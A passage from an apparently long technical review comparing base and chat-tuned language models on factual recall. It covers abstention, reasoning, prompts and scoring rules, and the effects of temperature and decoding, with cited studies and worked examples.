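Alibaba's model refused to write nearly half of the biographies but still made more supported claims than either of the other two models, because it wrote more about the remaining people. It made about 39 claims per biography, compared with 28 for the Open Assistant model. On the 500 other subjects, it refused 85 times, and 85.9% of its claims were supported, compared with 76.6% for the Open Assistant model.

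The percentage is higher partly because a model that declines to write about obscure people is left with the easier ones, but useful abstention should have that effect. Becker and colleagues found that almost all the subjects the more cautious models refused were ones about which the plain SFT model made false claims, although the cautious models also refused some well-known subjects. There is no score for the few-shot base model, so it isn't clear whether Alibaba's model is more accurate than its base.

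Finished chat models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, out of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

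Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the rate is the share of the other 40 that a model gets wrong instead of abstaining. A model with a rate of 59% gets about 24 wrong and abstains on 16, while one with a rate of 4% gets about two wrong and abstains on 38. A base model that answers everything has a rate of 100%. Tuning can therefore remove nearly all guessing or leave more than half of it, depending on the developer. A low rate has a drawback if the model also withholds answers it would have got right.

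### Abstention without tuning

A few-shot prompt can also contain examples of not answering. Khalil and Mourad's examples ending in "none" come close, but "none" meant that the correct list was empty, not that the model lacked the answer.

Examples that end in "I don't know" pose a harder problem because they show the model how to word such an answer and roughly how often to give it, but not which new questions it can't answer. When Kang and colleagues tuned a model to decline randomly chosen questions, it learned to decline regardless of how familiar the question was. A prompt might have the same effect unless the tester first finds out which questions the base model can't answer. None of the matched-pair studies above tested such a prompt, so it is unclear how well it works.

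A program can also make the decision for the base model. For each question, Fadeeva and colleagues drew ten answers y₁ to y₁₀ and compared them with the greedy answer y*. Their simplest measure of uncertainty is the average disagreement

U = (1/10) · Σ [1 − s(yᵢ, y*)]

where s is the similarity in meaning between two answers, from 0 to 1. They then tested how well a program could remove bad answers by discarding those with the highest U. A score of 1 means that it discards answers in the best possible order, and 0 means that it does no better than discarding at random.

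| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.505 | 0.379 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.630 | 0.206 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.477 | 0.327 |

Disagreement predicted errors better in all three base models than in their tuned versions. A program that replaced uncertain answers with "I don't know" would therefore probably choose which answers to replace more accurately with a base model. These results are averages over six tests, though, and only two of the tests are closed-book. Asking the six models directly whether their own answers were true hardly worked, with scores between −0.114 and 0.110.

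A base model can thus also be made to abstain, since its samples contain the information a program needs to decide when to withhold an answer. Abstaining is still more practical with a well-tuned model, which can decline in a single reply, while this method takes ten extra samples and a second network to compare them.

### Why reasoning can help recall

Reasoning before answering clearly helps with mathematics. Experiments that switch reasoning on and off in the same model show that it often also helps with questions that require no deduction, such as when someone was born.

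*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) compared models with reasoning on and with it switched off by forcing the model to leave its reasoning section empty. Reasoning raised the TriviaQA score of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from 45.2% to 60.1%, and that of Olmo-3-7B-Think from 41.4% to 55.1%. A model with 1.5 billion weights gained only 0.9 points, perhaps because it stored few facts to retrieve. An empty reasoning section is unusual for models trained to reason, so the scores without reasoning may be artificially low.

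*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) used models whose developers had trained them to work in both modes. It tested two explanations, mainly on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One is that reasoning gives the network more computation before it answers, because each token it writes involves another pass through its layers.

One experiment replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. On SimpleQA Verified, accuracy rose with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

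The other explanation is that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to produce. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. The researchers extracted such facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as context with reasoning switched off. This worked considerably better than supplying meaningless text of similar length. In the Nepal example, a list of the first nine kings was enough for the model to answer correctly.

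Breaking a complex question into steps doesn't seem to explain the gains from reasoning. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified require only one fact, and reasoning did not help more on the complex ones, although there were too few of those to compare precisely.

Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. In Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall of facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages by 20.1 points, compared with 11.3 for facts from popular pages. Among models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. For facts the model apparently had not stored, the figure was at most 20%. The difference between stored and unstored facts should have been smaller if reasoning mainly produced better guesses.

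The related facts can be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in 100 reasoning texts per question. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4% of the texts whose facts were all correct, and in 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which accounts for some of the difference, but a gap remained between texts about the same question. Keeping only the texts whose facts passed the check would raise accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%, though a model answering from memory does not have this check.

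All of these experiments compare a tuned model with itself, so reasoning may only restore accuracy lost in tuning. *DeepSeek-V4* fits that pattern, since both of its tuned models scored below their base models without thinking and above them at maximum effort. More tuning aimed at recall can also improve accuracy. Reinforcement learning on trivia questions raised GPT-OSS-20B from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA in Ma and Hewitt's study. Yang and colleagues raised the tuned Llama 3.1 8B from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions without any reasoning, and Qwen2.5 72B from 34.6% to 49.6%.

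### Reasoning models against their base models

Yao and colleagues directly compared tuned models with base models. They gave each base model three solved examples, and put the same examples in the user's message for models that need a chat format. A language model judged the answers. The table shows the eight pairs that start from a base model. In the table, "Examples" means SFT on long reasoning texts, often written by a stronger model, and "RL" means reinforcement learning.

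| Base model and reasoning model | Training | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, tuned | SimpleQA, base | SimpleQA, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B, GLM-4-Z1-32B | Examples, then RL | 68.1 | 70.8 | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, Qwen3-14B | Examples | 60.6 | 62.3 | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DeepSeek-R1 distilled version | Examples | 64.3 | 58.6 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek-R1 distilled version | Examples | 64.1 | 63.0 | 9.7 | 7.4 |
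| Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-R1 distilled version | Examples | 63.2 | 47.2 | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| MiMo-7B, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL | 45.4 | 15.5 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DeepMath-Zero | RL | 54.5 | 34.4 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL | 64.1 | 58.5 | 9.7 | 5.9 |

The reasoning model scored higher on TriviaQA in only two of the eight pairs, even though it could reason before answering. Yao and colleagues conclude that reasoning training improves accuracy when developers use both training steps and tends to reduce it when they use only one. All four models in their study that had both steps improved on both tests, but they compared only GLM-4-Z1-32B with a base model. They compared the other three with an ordinary chat-tuned model or with the same model's non-reasoning mode.

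Some of the heavy losses have causes other than lost knowledge. MiMo fell 30 points after training without any examples of how to reason, and models trained this way often repeated the same flawed idea or gave a final answer that contradicted their reasoning. Developers mostly use such models as an intermediate step towards a finished model, so their scores are weak evidence about the accuracy of chat products.

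### Why reasoning training can increase hallucination

The evidence conflicts even when studies compare the same two models. Yao and colleagues found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than the ordinary chat model DeepSeek-V3 on TriviaQA (79.0% to 76.8%) and SimpleQA (28.5% to 23.8%), but Li and Ng found that R1 hallucinated more than V3 on their three tests. Both results can be right, because TriviaQA and SimpleQA measure whether a model can find a fact, while Li and Ng's tests include a tempting falsehood. A model that explores many possibilities may be more likely to find the fact and also more likely to reason its way to the falsehood. Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 incorrectly, and traced most of the errors to false steps in R1's reasoning.

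They also argue that the usual reward does little to correct confident errors. Suppose a right answer y to question x earns R(y) = 1 and any other answer earns 0. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, training changes the weights in the direction

E[R(y) · ∇ log π(y|x)]

which is the average over the model's own answers. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, R is 0 every time, the average is zero, and nothing changes. An answer of "I don't know" earns 0 as well, so the model has no reason to prefer it to a guess. Li and Ng reduced hallucination by also rewarding each reasoning sentence that the evidence supported and penalising each one that it contradicted.

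The same kind of reward can undo abstention that a model has already learned. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that standard reinforcement learning could cut a model's refusal rate on unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%. Atmakuru and Goyal found a smaller effect with facts, where their models became less likely to reject false statements that training had rewarded. A 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, concludes that there is growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but that researchers still disagree about models that have had the full sequence of tuning.

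Models' loss of the ability to abstain seems fairly easy to prevent, at least in mathematics. When Shi and colleagues made 10% of the training problems unanswerable, the models recovered much of their ability to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

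## How prompts, examples and scoring rules change the comparison

Several of the studies that disagree about chat tuning gave the base and tuned models different prompts or scored their answers differently. Changing the prompt or scoring rule can change which model scores higher, so a tester has to settle both before treating a gap in scores as evidence that one model knows more.

### Separating the weights from the interface

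A matched pair gives the tester two choices, which weights to run and which prompt format to use. Together they make four possible tests:

| | Completion prompt | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | A | B |
| Tuned weights | C | D |

If the letters stand for scores, C − A is the effect of changing the weights with the same prompt, and D − C is the effect of the interface on the tuned model. Many comparisons report only D − A, which is the sum of these two effects.

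Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, used tests A, C and D to measure how often models deny having feelings or abilities when asked about themselves. Across eight matched pairs, the rate was 12% in A, 36% in C and 53% in D. The tuned weights added 24 points and the chat interface added another 17. Comparing only A and D would have attributed the whole 41-point increase to tuning. Khalil and Mourad ran the same three tests on factual recall and found that nearly all of gemma-3-27b's loss came from the tuned weights.

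The chat template, the hidden markers around each message, can matter much more in other tasks. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026), researchers altered the internal activations of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to make it pick a particular fact from its prompt. This worked in 72.2% of cases with a plain prompt and in 48.0% with the chat template. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that adding the template lowered accuracy on mathematics problems in all six models tested. Neither task involves recalling facts from memory, but a tester can't assume that the template is harmless.

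*LLM DNA* (2025) argues that leaving out the template makes the comparison fairer. Its method for detecting related models from their responses became 1–3% more accurate without templates. This is a good reason to omit templates when looking for related models, but a weaker one when measuring knowledge, because an unfamiliar format can lower a tuned model's score. It is therefore safer to run both C and D.

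Test B is seldom usable because chat templates contain special tokens that a base model may never have learned to process. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given them. A low score in B would then reflect the format rather than the facts stored in the model's weights.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) managed to run all four tests in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, which studies whether models give up a right answer when the user suggests a wrong one. Their questions were multiple-choice, and they wrote "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply, so a base model only had to supply a letter. The base versions of OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 nearly always supplied one. The base version of Mistral gave no readable letter in 9.9% of its MMLU trials with the template, compared with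 4.9% without it. Base models can go wrong in far more ways when the questions are open-ended.

In the same study, the effect of the interface differed between models. The template greatly increased the confidence of the tuned versions of Mistral and Qwen2.5 in their answers, but made little difference to the tuned Llama 3.1. One family's D − C is therefore not a reliable estimate of another's.

### When only one version gets examples

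*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) compared base models with their tuned versions on questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items. The tuned models did better, even though the base models got five solved examples and the tuned models got none. On the simpler lists, Gemma 4 31B scored 12.6% before tuning and 22.0% after, with thinking turned off, and two Qwen 3.5 models also improved.

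Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran argue that their comparison isolates the effect of training, because a base model needs examples to understand the required format. But the models they compare differ in both their weights and the examples they receive. They also put the base models' prompts in a minimal chat template, which may have lowered those models' scores.

Poor formatting probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Across both types of list, Qwen 3.5 35B scored 8.6% before tuning and 13.4% after. In 24.4% of its responses, the base model gave no list or mixed two list formats. Even if all of these responses scored zero, replacing those zeros with the average score of the rest would raise the base model's score only to 11.4%. These are recent models, and the result supports the view that chat-tuned models can be at least as accurate as their base models. Testing the tuned models with the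 same five examples, and the base models without the template, would strengthen that support considerably.

### What solved examples contribute

Yuan and colleagues tested every model on FACT-BENCH with different numbers of examples. The table gives scores in per cent for three matched pairs of models. The looser scoring rule accepts any output that contains the right answer.

| Model | Exact match, no examples | 1 example | 6 examples | 10 examples | Looser rule, no examples | Looser rule, 10 examples |
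|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 14.7 | 33.3 | 35.6 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 36.8 |
| Vicuna-7B (tuned) | 24.7 | 31.2 | 30.1 | 31.0 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 26.6 | 39.1 | 42.1 | 42.3 | 30.9 | 43.8 |
| Falcon-40B-instruct | 22.0 | 38.9 | 40.4 | 40.0 | 40.3 | 41.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.5 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 40.8 | 29.3 | 42.6 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 26.0 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 27.2 | 29.3 | 30.8 |

The first example usually helps most. In tests of the LLaMA models with every number of examples from zero to ten, scores flattened after three to five.

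Tuned models gain less from examples than base models do. Averaged over the eleven matched pairs in the study, ten examples raised exact match by 16.2 points in base models and 8.7 in tuned ones. Under the looser rule, the gains were only 4.5 and 1.5 points. The examples therefore mostly teach the form of the answer, which tuned models have partly learned already. The exceptions are Falcon-40B and Mistral-7B, whose base versions gained about 13 points under the looser rule, so the examples must have made their answers more accurate as well as shorter.

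In mathematics, examples can matter more to the tuned model. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each school mathematics problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. With eight worked examples, Llama 3 70B solved 95.4% before tuning and 91.5% after. Without examples, the tuned version trailed by 32.7 points. The two versions generated their attempts in different ways, so the gap isn't purely an effect of tuning, but omitting examples doesn't always favour the tuned model.

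### Examples with false answers

Early evidence suggested that it hardly mattered whether the answers in the examples were true, as would be expected if examples only showed the format. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) tested classification and multiple-choice tasks and found that examples with only wrong labels often kept more than 90% of the benefit of correct ones. In such tasks, an example with a wrong label still shows which labels are allowed. But in *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), wrong labels on tasks of this kind lowered the accuracy of the base model GPT-J, and on most datasets the drop grew with the number of examples.

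Yuan and colleagues replaced the answers to their ten factual example questions with random ones of the same kind, such as "United States Marine Corps" for a man who had served in the Royal Navy. LLaMA-65B's exact-match score fell from 52.5% to 29.5%, and Falcon-180B's from 53.5% to 37.1%. Smaller models' scores hardly changed.

The researchers then chose examples according to whether the model could answer the questions. Ten false answers reduced LLaMA-65B's score to 26.6% when it could answer the questions, but only to 42.9% when it couldn't. The format was the same in both cases, so the additional loss must depend on the examples contradicting answers the model could already give. Ten such examples had little effect on LLaMA-13B, but 32 cut its score from 41.3% to 24.5%.

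A large base model apparently uses the examples to predict how truthful the rest of the text will be. If the answers so far are false, another false answer becomes more likely. True examples may help in the same way, by indicating that the text is a reliable quiz, but they have less room to raise accuracy than false examples have to lower it. Under the looser rule, ten true examples raised LLaMA-65B's score from 49.2% to 54.1%, though some of that gain may have other causes.

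Tuned models lost less accuracy than their base versions when the examples in the prompt gave false answers. An error in the examples therefore biases the comparison against the base model, particularly a large one. The tester doesn't need to choose example questions that the model can answer, because examples with true answers worked about equally well whether or not the model could answer the questions.

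The choice of examples in a prompt can affect accuracy even when every example is correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the inputs of examples while keeping the examples correct, and found that accuracy could drop substantially, especially in smaller models and on harder tasks. They tested sentiment, logic and mathematics, not factual recall, but the result is a good reason to repeat a comparison with several sets of examples.

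### How the scoring rule can reverse a result

Without examples in the prompt, LLaMA-7B scores 14.7% on FACT-BENCH by exact match and 35.2% under a looser scoring rule. Its tuned version, Vicuna-7B, scores 24.7% and 33.3%. The tuned model therefore leads by 10 points under exact match but trails by about 2 under the looser rule, although the outputs are the same. Across all eleven pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model scores higher by exact match in six pairs with no examples, but in only one pair with ten examples.

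Suppose a model's response is "Edgar Froese founded Tangerine Dream in West Berlin in 1967", and the accepted answer is "Edgar Froese". Exact match gives this response 0 and the looser rule gives it 1. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024) also defines scores that count words. Recall is 1, because the response contains both words of the accepted answer. Precision is 2/10, because two of the response's ten words are in the accepted answer. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.33.

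The looser rule is also flawed because it would accept a response that names three possible founders, as long as Froese is one of them. A rambling response from a base model has more chances to include the right name, which could explain why LLaMA-7B scored slightly higher under this rule with no examples than with one.

Yuan and colleagues write in their summary that, without examples, base models outperform their tuned versions under the looser rule, but their figures for Falcon-40B show the opposite. The base version scores 30.9% and the tuned version 40.3%. The gap also appears on the full set of 15,000 questions, at 28.6% against 36.9%, so it is not due to chance. A single example raises the base version's score to 40.5% and barely changes the tuned version's, at 40.8%, so most of the tuned version's apparent advantage came from a prompt that the base model handled badly.

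Scoring every model with the same evaluation program doesn't guarantee fair scores. Hong and colleagues did this, and the largest gain in factuality they found was 11.3 points, between Llama 2 7B and Vicuna-7B, which was tuned from it. But Llama 2 7B scored only 9% on TriviaQA, compared with 27% on Natural Questions, while other models in the study, such as Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B, scored more than twice as high on TriviaQA as on Natural Questions. The most likely explanation is that the program cut off or misread Llama 2's answers.

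Vicuna-7B scored 56% on TriviaQA. The factuality score is an average of six tests, so TriviaQA accounts for about 8 points of the 11.3-point gain. On the study's other two tests of open-ended recall, Vicuna-7B did slightly worse than the base model, scoring 21% against 27% on Natural Questions and 24% against 26% on PopQA. Tuning may therefore have slightly reduced recall, even in what looks like its best result.

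Graders that try to recognise equivalent answers also disagree. Munjal and colleagues scored the same mathematics answers with two programs. The tuned Qwen3-14B trailed its base model by 10.8 points under the first program and by 0.8 under the second. The tuned Kimi K2 led its base model by 0.4 points under the first and trailed it by 0.4 under the second.

A language model can judge whether a factual answer matches the reference answer in meaning. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that such a judge agreed with human graders on 92.8% of 3,313 list items, compared with 89.3% for a rule based on shared words. They checked it only on answers from tuned models, so its accuracy on a base model's untidier output is less certain.

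### Right, wrong and withheld answers

Even with perfect grading, evaluators must decide how to count abstentions. Suppose a base model answers all 100 questions and gets 55 right, while its tuned version answers 70, gets 50 right and declines the other 30.

| Measure | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, declined | 55, 45, 0 | 50, 20, 30 |
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 55% | 50% |
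| Precision (right answers out of those given) | 55% | 71% |
| One point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong one | 10 | 30 |

The base model wins on accuracy and the tuned model on the other two measures. If each wrong answer loses λ points, the base model scores 55 − 45λ and the tuned model scores 50 − 20λ. The scores are equal at λ = 0.2, so the tuned model does better whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than a fifth of the credit for a right one. A pub quiz has no such penalty, but for a medical question the harm from a wrong answer may be many times the value of a right one.

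The tuned model's higher precision and lower accuracy could both come from declining 30 questions rather than from a difference in knowledge. If a program withheld the base model's 30 least certain answers, and 25 of those were wrong, the base model would have 50 right and 20 wrong, the same result as the tuned model. If the tester made the tuned model guess on the 30 questions it declined, and it got six right, its accuracy would rise to 56%.

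Some tests use a single score to measure both how many facts a model recalls and whether it returns nothing when there is no correct answer. In Khalil and Mourad's competition, nearly a fifth of the correct lists are empty, so a system that always returned an empty list would score almost 0.2. One model can therefore outscore another on such a test by recalling more facts or by correctly returning more empty lists.

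### Long answers and lists

The number of claims in a long answer also depends on the model. For example, a base model might write a biography with 20 claims, 14 of them true, while the tuned version writes one with 40 claims, 22 of them true.

| Measure | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| True and false claims | 14, 6 | 22, 18 |
| Precision | 70% | 55% |
| One point for a true claim, minus one for a false one | 8 | 4 |
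| Share of 40 facts that a reader wants | 35% | 55% |
| F1 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

The fourth row assumes that all the true claims are among the 40 facts the reader wants. The base model's biography has higher precision, but the tuned model's contains more true claims. The tuned biography scores higher overall if the penalty for a false claim is less than two-thirds of the credit for a true one. FActScore measures precision, so it would rank the base model first, as it did with Llama 2 70B in FLAME.

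Omissions are easier to measure in lists because the reference answer shows how many items there should be. In an example from Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, the answer is four songs with their years, and the model gives two of them, both correct. Precision is 1.00, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.67. The separate format score is 0 because the benchmark requires at least three items.

Gemma 4 31B gave too few items in 3.6% of its responses before tuning and 29.0% after. These responses were always incomplete, because every reference list had at least three items, but a score based on precision alone would not penalise the missing items.

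### A protocol for prompts and scoring

1. Give the base and tuned weights the same completion prompt, then test the tuned model again in its own chat template. Report all three scores. Add the base model in the chat template only if a trial run produces readable answers.
2. Use at least five solved examples, with the same instruction and examples for both versions. Also test the tuned model without examples, since that is how most people use it.
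3. Check that every example answer is true, and include each type of answer in the test, such as names, dates and numbers. Repeat the comparison with several sets of examples.
4. Choose the wording on separate questions, and try equally many wordings for each version.
5. Read a sample of the rejected answers from each version before trusting the totals. Look for cut-off text, extra questions after the answer and correct answers in an unexpected form.
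6. Grade both versions by meaning with the same judge, check the judge by hand on each version separately, and report exact match alongside.
7. Report the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers, and state the penalty behind any combined score. To compare knowledge, ask the declined questions again and require a guess.
8. For long answers, count the true and false claims and request similar lengths from both versions. For lists, report precision and recall separately.

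## How temperature and greedy decoding change the comparison

Changing the *decoding method*, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text, can change which of two models scores higher on a factual test, even if the prompt and scoring rule stay the same. Base models tend to spread their probability over more answers than chat-tuned models do, so the same decoding setting can lower one version's accuracy more than the other's.

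### From probabilities to an answer

At each step, the network gives every possible next token i a score z_i. The program converts the scores into probabilities using the temperature T:

p_i(T) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

At temperature T = 1, the program samples each token using the model's own probabilities. At any other temperature, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, for example, it squares the probabilities, so a token that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more equal. The most probable token still ranks first, and the rest keep their ranks too. As T approaches zero, the most probable token's probability approaches one, which gives greedy decoding.

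*Nucleus sampling*, or top-p sampling, excludes improbable tokens from sampling. The program starts with the most probable token and adds others in descending order of probability until the group's total probability reaches p, often 0.9 or 0.95. It then draws the next token from that group.

A tester who keeps the default settings may run two models at very different temperatures. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, lists a default of 0.6 for the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, 0.8 for the popular program llama.cpp, and 1.0 for OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces. Mistral recommends 0.15 for some of its models.

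### A reversal on two questions

Suppose a base model and its tuned version answer two questions with single-token answers, and the probabilities at T = 1 are as follows.

| Question and model | Right answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1, base | 0.55 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 |
| Question 1, tuned | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Question 2, base | 0.40 | 0.35, 0.25 |
| Question 2, tuned | 0.10 | 0.85, 0.05 |

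A model's expected accuracy is its probability of drawing the right answer, averaged across the questions. At T = 0.5, the base model's chance of answering question 1 correctly is 0.55² / (0.55² + 3 × 0.15²), or 0.82. On question 2 it is 0.46, so the average is 64%. The same calculation gives the other figures.

| Decoding | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 38% | 48% |
| T = 1 | 47.5% | 50% |
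| T = 0.5 | 64% | 50% |
| Greedy | 100% | 50% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9, T = 1 | 47.5% | 55% |

The tuned model is slightly more accurate at T = 1, the two are level at about T = 0.88, and the base model is much more accurate under greedy decoding. The base model's most probable answer is correct in both cases, but sampling often picks another one. The tuned model's most probable answer is wrong in one case but has a high probability in both, so temperature hardly affects its score.

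Nucleus sampling also affects the two models differently. With p = 0.9, it removes the tuned model's only wrong answer to question 1 but none of the base model's answers.

Greedy decoding does not always favour the base model this much. If the base model's two most probable answers to question 2 swapped probabilities, it would score 50% under greedy decoding, the same as the tuned model. How much a model gains from greedy decoding depends on how often its most probable answer is right.

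### Why tuned models react less to temperature

When one answer already has nearly all the probability, a moderate change in temperature makes little difference. Preference tuning pushes models towards this state because it raises the probability of whichever response scores best, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to match the range of responses in its examples.

In RLHF, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward if the model moves away from its starting point. If r(y) is the reward for answer y and β is the weight of the penalty, the best distribution the model can reach is

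p_new(y) = p_old(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Take β = 0.5, and suppose the reward model gives the right answer to question 1 one point more than the others. The odds of that answer then rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its probability goes from 0.55 to 0.90. Now suppose that on question 2 the reward model prefers the wrong answer with a probability of 0.35, by the same margin. That answer rises to 0.80 and the right one falls from 0.40 to 0.12, close to the tuned figures in the example. Preference tuning can thus sharpen a model's probabilities and also change which answer comes first. A higher temperature can reverse some of the sharpening, but it cannot restore the old order.

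Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) observed the loss of variety directly in *Llama 2*. They gave successive versions of Llama 2-Chat ten factual and ten creative prompts, drew 25 responses to each at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, and measured how similar the responses were. On factual prompts, such as asking for a country's capital, the versions trained with RLHF increasingly gave the same response even at high temperatures. On creative prompts, a higher temperature still produced more variety. They compared the RLHF versions with an SFT version rather than the base model. They also didn't measure accuracy, so a model that always gave the same wrong capital would look as stable as one that always gave the right one.

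A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers it gives a 70% probability are correct about 70% of the time. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) found that Anthropic's large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. An RLHF model made from the same family looked badly miscalibrated, but raising its temperature to 2.5, which flattens its sharper probabilities, largely fixed this on three tests. At that temperature, a 97% preference for one of two answers becomes 80%.

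If tuning only sharpened the probabilities by this factor of 2.5, comparing both versions at T = 1 would be like comparing the base model at T = 1 with itself at T = 0.4. This was a quick experiment with one kind of RLHF model, and Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't repair. The factor should not be used as a general conversion rate, but it does show that two models run at the same temperature may not have equally sharp probabilities.

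### Matching sharpness instead of temperature

A tester could instead give the two models the same *entropy*, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability. With natural logarithms, the base model in the two-question example has an average entropy of 1.13 at T = 1, and the tuned model 0.42. Lowering the base model's temperature to about 0.2 brings its entropy down to 0.42 and gives it an expected accuracy of 81%. The tuned model is 2.5 points more accurate when both models run at T = 1, but the base model leads by 31 points when their entropies are matched.

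In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) matched entropy when comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. In the mathematics tests, reinforcement learning started from base models, with no SFT in between. Both versions ran at a temperature of 0.6 with nucleus sampling at p = 0.95, and neither received solved examples.

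The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them in the number of problems solved at least once. On one mathematics test, the base version of a 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. This is what we would expect if training had concentrated probability on fewer solutions.

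The researchers then raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's at a temperature of 0.6. The trained model solved slightly more problems over many attempts, but still fewer than the base model. Its lower entropy therefore explained only part of the difference.

The result supports matching entropy as a check, but it doesn't show what would happen with factual questions. A mathematics problem can have many valid routes to the answer, and a base model may find one given enough samples. Recalling a birthplace doesn't offer the same choice. Matching average entropy is also imprecise, because two models can have the same average while having high entropy on different questions.

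### Long answers at high temperature

Tuned models can still become much less accurate when the temperature rises, especially if they write at length before answering. La Rosa tested 13 tuned open models on school mathematics and MMLU-Pro in September 2026. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, while the other seven lost at most 10.

At temperature 1.3, many more of the six models' responses ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, but wrong answers did not become more common. La Rosa had another model label such responses from Llama 3.1 8B, and those had turned into incoherent text. Longer responses are much more likely to fail this way. If each token had a 0.1% chance of making the text incoherent, a five-token answer would fail 0.5% of the time and a 400-token answer 33% of the time. The median MMLU-Pro response at temperature 0.7 was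 398 tokens long.

The tuning recipe made a clear difference. Hermes-3-8B and the standard tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B come from the same base model, but Hermes lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro and the standard version lost 38. The study did not test the base model, so we can't tell whether either recipe made it more or less robust. It also used only 50 questions per test. La Rosa cites Grover (2026), who credits instruction tuning with most of a model's robustness to temperature, though the most robust models in that study scored only 11–30% on its artificial tasks.

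Short factual answers are less exposed to this problem than long reasoning. If a test lets the tuned model reason but has the base model answer in a few words, the tuned model has far more chances to go wrong because of temperature. Nucleus sampling and similar methods, which remove improbable tokens, recovered most of the lost accuracy. On each test, the best of these methods brought the fragile models to within six points of their accuracy at temperature 0.7.

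### Temperature and factual accuracy

*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) found that greedy decoding clearly made base models' facts more reliable. The researchers had base models of five sizes continue true and false statements, and counted how many names in the continuations, including dates and places, did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. The table shows the results for three of the models when continuing true statements.

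| Size of base model | Unsupported names, greedy | Unsupported names, nucleus (p = 0.9) | Repetition, greedy | Repetition, nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million weights | 48.6% | 63.7% | 59.1% | 0.6% |
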